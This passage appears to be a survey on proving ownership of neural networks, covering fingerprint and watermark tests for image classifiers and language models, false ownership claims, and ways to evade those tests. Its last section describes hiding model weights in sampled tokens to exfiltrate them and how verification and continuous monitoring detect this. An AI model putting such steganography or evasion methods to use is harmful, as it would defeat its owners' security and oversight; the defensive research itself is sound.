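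| Extracted with Knockoff Nets | 74.4% | 0.715 | 0.436 | Copy |
| Extracted with images synthesised from noise | 67.1% | 0.144 | 0.249 | Copy |
| Extracted with variations on a few images | 40.3% | 0.497 | 0.541 | Not a copy |
| Fine-tuned on leaked test inputs | 81.4% | 0.985 | 0.665 | Not a copy |
| Trained to resist adversarial examples | 74.5% | 0.939 | 0.637 | Not a copy |

DeepJudge identified every fine-tuned or pruned copy on three image datasets and one dataset of spoken words. The white-box distances separated copies from independent networks even more widely.

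The evidence on extraction is weaker. Chen and colleagues reasonably dismiss the surrogate with 40.3 percent accuracy as a failed theft. The other two CIFAR-10 surrogates lost 10.4 and 17.7 points of accuracy, so they too would have exceeded the 2022 watermark study's five-point limit on stealing loss. Only one kind of surrogate in the extraction tests, trained on handwritten digits, met that limit, and DeepJudge detected it easily. The distances shrank as extraction improved, which suggests better surrogates would be easier to detect. The tests didn't include extraction on ImageNet or the combined attack that removed all eleven watermarks.

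The last two rows of the table show thieves who adapted to the test. The first had obtained the test inputs and trained the stolen network to classify them correctly. The second knew only which distances DeepJudge measures. Both escaped the black-box test, but the white-box distances still exposed them. The black-box test caught the first thief when it used new inputs made from different images, and the second when it used inputs made from images that were difficult for the owner's network. An owner with only black-box access would have to know or guess that the test inputs needed to be changed.

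Another adaptive thief tried to fool the white-box distances and changed two of the four, but the model's accuracy fell to 71.9 percent and the overall vote still identified it as stolen. Chen and colleagues also retrained a stolen network to read house numbers. Its outputs no longer matched the owner's classes, so the black-box distances did not apply, but all four white-box distances, measured on its early layers, identified it as stolen.

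That last success could become a problem for innocent developers. All the independent networks in the study were trained from scratch, but many developers start from a public pretrained network. Two companies that adapted the same one would probably have models with similar early layers, and DeepJudge might wrongly identify one company's model as a copy of the other's.

### Evidence from a dishonest accuser

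An accuser can also cause such a mistake on purpose. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers a judge who must decide between an accuser and a suspect. The most obvious way for the accuser to cheat is to study the suspect's network and then devise triggers that match it. To prevent this, the accuser must register a timestamped cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model and the triggers without revealing them. The judge checks that enough triggers work on both networks, that the accuser has not changed the evidence since registering it, and that the accuser's date precedes any date the suspect can show.

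An accuser can pass all these checks with evidence prepared before the suspect's network exists. This works because adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool one network, often transfer to others trained for the same task. The accuser trains a network on similar data, makes images that reliably produce particular wrong answers, and registers the images with those answers as a trigger set. When someone later trains an independent network for the same task, many of the triggers work on it too.

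Even in the scheme of Adi and colleagues, where an honest owner's triggers are unrelated images with random labels, the judge could not tell how the accuser made the images, because the judge checks only that each network gives the registered label and that the label is wrong. The usual estimates of accidental matches do not help either, because they assume random labels.

Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and argued that all are vulnerable to this attack. They tested it on five: Adi's scheme, the entangled watermark, DAWN, a fingerprint made of adversarial examples, and dataset inference, which looks for signs that a network learned from the owner's private data. False claims succeeded against all five, on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and on Amazon's image recognition service, Rekognition. The attack does not apply to watermarks read directly from the weights, such as Uchida's,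 but those were among the easiest to remove.

The judge also has to choose a threshold. Setting it at the highest score among independent networks lets the judge catch most thieves but makes false claims easy. False claims become hard if the threshold is the lowest score among networks extracted from the accuser's model, but a thief then needs to weaken the match only slightly to escape. Liu and colleagues consider an average of the two groups' scores the most sensible choice in practice.

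DeepJudge could be vulnerable too, since its black-box tests also use adversarial examples. When Chen and colleagues allowed alterations three times as large, the robustness distance of independent networks fell from about 0.92 to 0.57, below the original threshold of 0.816. DeepJudge recalculates the threshold for each set of tests. The new threshold was 0.489, so the independent networks were not judged to be copies. This prevents false accusations only if someone other than the accuser supplies the networks used to calculate the threshold.

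*FIT-Print* (2025) reports successful false claims against three fingerprinting methods that compare networks' answers to test inputs. On the accuser's inputs, independent networks were on average about as close to the source model as real copies, or closer. The paper proposes targeted fingerprints, which compare the suspect's answers with a signature fixed in advance instead of with the source model's answers.

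These frauds work because the accuser chooses the evidence, and a timestamp shows only when the accuser chose it. A trusted registrar could select the trigger images, assign them random labels, and give both to the owner before training. An unrelated network would then match the labels only by chance. This would work for Adi's scheme, but a fingerprint has to be generated from the finished model, so the registrar would need access to that model.

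The judge could also try the registered triggers on other networks for the same task, especially ones older than the accuser's. An older network cannot be a copy, so if it gives the chosen answers too, the triggers are not evidence of theft. This check takes little work where many public networks exist. For a specialised task, the judge might have to train several networks to test one accusation.

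## Ownership tests for language model weights

The S&P 2025 contents list (IEEE, 2025) has three papers with "watermarking" in the title, all about marks in generated content. Two more papers cover auditing the copyright of datasets and detecting the unauthorised use of data in image generators. No title in the list concerns proving who owns a network's weights. The work described below on recognising copied language models appeared mostly at general AI conferences such as ICLR, NeurIPS and AAAI.

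### How a copied language model changes

People who obtain a language model's weights usually change them. They fine-tune the model on their own data, merge it with another model by averaging the weights, or quantize it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so quantization shifts nearly every weight a little. Because honest users make these changes routinely, a thief can make them without drawing attention.

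Merging shows why some evidence lasts longer than other evidence. Suppose the owner starts from weights W and embeds a mark by changing them to W + Δ. A thief then averages the marked model with another model that someone fine-tuned from the same base, W + Γ:

½(W + Δ) + ½(W + Γ) = W + ½Δ + ½Γ

The merger halves the change that carries the mark but leaves W intact. A test that reads the mark might fail, but the merger would hardly affect a test that compares the bulk of the weights.

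A host can also change a model's answers without changing its weights, for example by adding standing instructions (a system prompt) or retrieved documents to every question. *SoK: Large Language Model Copyright Auditing via Fingerprinting* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 versions of seven base models, made with 13 techniques that include fine-tuning, quantization, system prompts and retrieval. The paper's taxonomy first divides fingerprinting methods by the access they need. White-box methods use the model's weights, its internal activity as it processes text, or the gradients computed backwards through it. Black-box methods use either general questions or questions aimed at a particular model.

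The kind of access an investigator has matters more for language models than for image classifiers. A thief who sells a stolen language model as an online service can refuse the investigator's queries, or reword or filter the answers.

### Comparing weight matrices

If an investigator can get the suspect's weights, the evidence is strong. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the weight matrices of two models directly, without any training. Subtracting one set of weights from the other would not be enough, because a thief can rearrange a model's weights without changing what the model does.

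Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers. The order of the list has no meaning, so a thief can shuffle the positions and flip some of the signs, provided that every layer gets the same treatment. A second disguise affects the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. In the basic form of attention, a layer multiplies the lists x and y of two tokens by matrices Q and K and takes the dot product:

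(xQ)(yK)ᵀ = xQKᵀyᵀ

Now the thief multiplies both matrices by a rotation R, for which RRᵀ is the identity matrix:

(QR)(KR)ᵀ = QRRᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ

Every number in Q and K may have changed, but the attention scores are the same as before.

Paper Notes' *AWM*, a third-party summary, describes how the method undoes both disguises.

1. It starts with the embedding layer, a table with one row for each token and one column for each position in the list. If two models share a vocabulary, a shuffled column still has the same pattern down the rows. The method searches for the one-to-one pairing of columns with the best overall match, which mathematicians call the linear assignment problem. A column that matches with its signs reversed gives away a flip.
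2. It then compares the Q and K matrices using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score based on how the rows of a matrix relate to one another. The dot products between the rows of Q are the entries of QQᵀ, and (QR)(QR)ᵀ = QQᵀ, so a rotation has no effect on them.

The first step is needed because CKA assumes that the rows of the two matrices correspond. The method uses an "unbiased" version of CKA, which corrects for chance similarity between matrices of limited size.

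Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, and it classified all 150 correctly. The related pairs covered six kinds of further training or alteration: supervised fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, extension to other media such as images, pruning, and upcycling (reusing a trained model's layers to build a larger one). Continued pretraining used up to 5.5 trillion tokens, according to Paper Notes. A comparison took less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

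Zeng and colleagues describe the risk of false positives as near zero, but finding no errors in 90 pairs doesn't establish that on its own. Even if the pairs were independent, the true error rate could be as high as 3.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, and pairs that share a model are not fully independent. The gap between the scores of related and unrelated pairs would be better evidence.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents another way to compare weights, called GhostSpec. It uses spectral signatures, which are numbers that describe a matrix and stay the same when someone disguises it. For example, a matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches space in different directions, and neither reordering nor rotating the matrix changes them. The paper mainly addresses cases where developers fine-tune an open model and then falsely claim to have trained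 it from scratch. At least one academic project has withdrawn a model after its authors acknowledged a licence violation of this general kind.

A match between weights shows common ancestry but not which model came first, so the owner still needs dated evidence. As with DeepJudge, models from two companies that built on the same public model would also match. The tests also miss extraction when the surrogate starts from random weights, because it has no inherited weights to compare.

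Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, raise a practical objection to any test that needs the suspect's weights. If an accusation were enough to obtain them, a company could falsely accuse a rival to get its model. A court could reduce this risk by having a neutral expert run the comparison and report only the score. AWM is quick enough for that, but the court would still have to make the suspect hand over the real weights of the model behind the service.

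### Reading a mark through the host's answers

Many embedded fingerprints for language models are trigger sets like that of Adi and colleagues, but they use a few fixed questions and odd answers instead of images and labels. These marks are watermarks by the usual definitions, but the language model papers call them fingerprints. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, point out that the memorised answers often don't survive fine-tuning or quantization, and that a host can easily spot and filter them. According to Xiong and colleagues, an owner who sues also has to reveal at least one question and its answer as proof, and the thief can then pass the pair on to others, who train their own stolen copies to forget it.

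iSeal, presented at AAAI 2026, tries to deal with a thief who has the weights and controls the service. It relies on a trusted registration authority and a trusted judge, who can only query the suspect.

1. The authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal characters. From the key it derives the starting weights of a small separate network, the encoder, and it chooses a set of ordinary texts.
2. The encoder turns each text into a scrambled code. The owner fine-tunes the language model to take the code and return the original text, with some redundancy added. The encoder's own weights never change, and the thief never gets them.
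3. In a dispute, the judge encodes one of the texts and sends the code to the suspect service. The judge then uses the redundancy to repair the answer and measures how closely it resembles the original, with a score called BLEU that counts shared words and phrases. A score above a threshold means that the model is stolen.
4. The judge uses a different text for the owner's next accusation, so knowing an old pair shouldn't help another thief.

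The redundancy comes from a Reed–Solomon code, the kind that lets a player read a scratched compact disc. A code that uses n symbols to carry a k-symbol message can correct up to (n − k)/2 wrong symbols. A common version uses 255 symbols to carry 223 and can correct up to 16.

The authority also protects innocent developers, because the accuser chooses neither the key nor the texts. The probability that two owners draw the same key is 1 in 16³², or about 3 in 10³⁹. In tests on eleven marked models, random codes and codes made with a wrong key never triggered the mark, even when the wrong key differed from the right one in only one place.

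Xiong and colleagues report that iSeal verified ownership every time on 12 language models of up to 13 billion parameters, against more than ten attacks. After fine-tuning on 52,000 instructions, iSeal still passed every test on all four models in the main comparison, while an older trigger-based scheme passed 73 to 76 percent. Instructional Fingerprinting, another older scheme, also passed every test after fine-tuning, but it did much worse when the thief trained the model to forget a revealed pair or altered the answers, for example by deleting words or substituting synonyms.

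Marking a 13-billion-parameter model takes about five minutes on one data-centre processor. The loss of quality varies by model. On SuperGLUE, a set of language comprehension tasks, two models lost one percentage point each, but Mistral 7B fell from 64 to 55 percent. Xiong and colleagues call the drop minimal, which seems wrong for Mistral. The two older schemes did more damage, lowering every model's score to about 50 percent.

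The more serious doubt is that a host could recognize the judge's questions, because encoded text doesn't look like natural language and few paying customers would send it. The host could refuse such inputs or pass them to a different model, and error correction cannot repair an answer that the stolen model never gave. The judge could treat a refusal as suspicious, but an honest service might also reject gibberish.

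The encoder's secrecy also has limits. Xiong and colleagues argue that a few observed pairs reveal nothing useful, because a small change in the text or the key changes about half of the code. But their standard encoder is a two-layer linear network, which is equivalent to a single matrix, and anyone with enough independent input-output pairs can in principle solve for it. The number of pairs a thief would need depends on the matrix's size and on how much information rounding destroys. It would therefore be safer for the judge to ask few questions and reveal even fewer of them.

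Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, use a cryptographic hash of the secret prompts to pick the answer to each one, so an accuser can't simply choose answers that other models already tend to give. The accuser could still try many sets of prompts until the hash happened to pick such answers. With ten prompts and 256 possible answers to each, the chance of at least two lucky matches is about 1 in 1,500, so an accuser with a computer would soon find a set that produced them. The chance of ten matches out of ten is 1 in 2⁸⁰, which is too small for this kind of search to succeed. The judge therefore has to demand more than a couple of matches.

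Gloaguen and colleagues replace the fixed questions with a whole subject area, and the odd answers with a faint statistical signal spread through the model's replies. In a common type of signal, the model uses tokens from a secret half of its vocabulary slightly more often than the rest. If it used them 60 percent of the time, 1,000 tokens would include 600 of them on average, compared with 500 in unmarked text. The standard deviation is about 16, so the excess is more than six standard deviations. If fine-tuning cut the rate to 55 percent, an investigator could reach the same certainty with four times as much text. The signal would also be harder for the host to filter, since no single reply looks strange.

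According to Promptfoo, a security company that catalogues attacks on language models, a host can suppress some embedded fingerprints by combining several models in its service. A thief might also look for the fingerprint directly. A fingerprint with fixed triggers is technically a backdoor, and the S&P 2025 programme includes *BAIT*, a scanner for backdoors in language models.

### Similar answers and traces of training

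An owner who embedded no watermark can still test whether another model was derived from theirs by comparing the models' outputs. Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, observe that a derived model's outputs stay noticeably similar to its parent's. Their test needs only black-box access and checks whether the suspect model's outputs are more similar to the supposed parent's than to those of unrelated models. The two benchmarks comprised more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

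For example, suppose the suspect and the supposed parent choose the same next token for 600 of 1,000 prompts, while the closest unrelated model agrees with the suspect on 450. If the two rates are independent, the difference of 15 percentage points is nearly seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Shared training data could still explain it. If the suspect and the supposed parent both specialise in medicine and none of the unrelated models do, they will agree more often even if neither is a copy of the other. The reliability of the result therefore depends on the choice of unrelated models, much as DeepJudge's thresholds depend on the networks used to set them.

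Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, avoid this dependence by using the order of the training data. Language models tend to memorise data from late in training better than data from early in training. Because the owner shuffled the data at random, an independently trained model should not have memorised the later examples in the owner's order better than the earlier ones. If the suspect model has, it probably derives from the owner's model.

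One can measure this by ranking the examples twice, by their position in the owner's training run and by how well the suspect model predicts them, and correlating the ranks. For an independent model, the expected correlation is zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n for n examples. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.01, so even a weak correlation of 0.05 would be five standard deviations from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues also consider an owner who cannot query the suspect model and has only text it produced.

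The calculation holds only if the owner fixed the order in advance. A dishonest accuser could measure how well the suspect model predicts each example, sort the examples accordingly, and present the result as the original training order. A timestamped commitment to the order, made before the suspect model existed, would rule this out. It would take far less storage than the logs that proof-of-learning requires.

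### Ownership tests and weight security

Like watermarks for image classifiers, these tests cannot prevent a theft or find a copy that the thief keeps private. Other research tries to detect the weights while they are being stolen. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who controls an inference server, a machine that runs the model for customers. The attacker hides the weights in the model's responses, a technique called steganography. A language model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence and picks one at random, so an attacker can send data by making the choice instead. A choice between two equally likely tokens carries one bit, and the customer sees only a normal reply.

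Rinberg and colleagues formalise this as a security game, a standard method in cryptography for defining what an attacker can do and what counts as winning. Their defence checks that the responses are what the model should have produced. A verifier that knows the prompt and the random numbers used for sampling can rerun the model and compare the tokens. Honest servers don't always match exactly, because small numerical differences between runs can change which token is chosen when the choice is close. Proof-of-learning has to allow a tolerance for the same reason. Rinberg and colleagues work out which differences are legitimate and introduce two ways to estimate them. They tested the defence on several open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and conclude that strong protection adds little to the cost of running a model.

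An attacker can still hide some data in the remaining close choices between tokens. A model with 30 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 480 billion bits. If a large service produced 100 billion tokens a day and each carried one hidden bit, the attacker could send out all the weights in about five days. If verification left only one usable token in a hundred, it would take 480 days. Quantizing the weights to four bits first would reduce that to 120 days.

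The guarantee depends on trust assumptions, which Rinberg and colleagues state as part of the scheme. Any such check presumably needs a machine that the attacker doesn't control and an unaltered copy of the model to run on it. The check also covers only the responses the server sends, so it would not detect an employee copying the weights onto a disk.

A verifier that runs every day also has many chances to raise a false alarm. With a 5 percent risk each day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent days is 79 percent. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) approaches detection with statistics designed for continuous monitoring. A typical anytime-valid test keeps a running score that starts at 1 and is not expected to grow as long as nothing is wrong. The probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. To limit the lifetime risk of a false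 alarm to 1 in 10,000, a verifier would raise the alarm when the score reached 10,000.

Checking responses for smuggled data would not help against model extraction, because the thief trains a surrogate model on the genuine answers. iSeal's mark is unlikely to carry over to the surrogate, since ordinary customers never send the encoded questions that reveal it. A signal spread through ordinary replies, like that of Gloaguen and colleagues, seems more likely to carry over if the thief's questions fall within the marked subject area.
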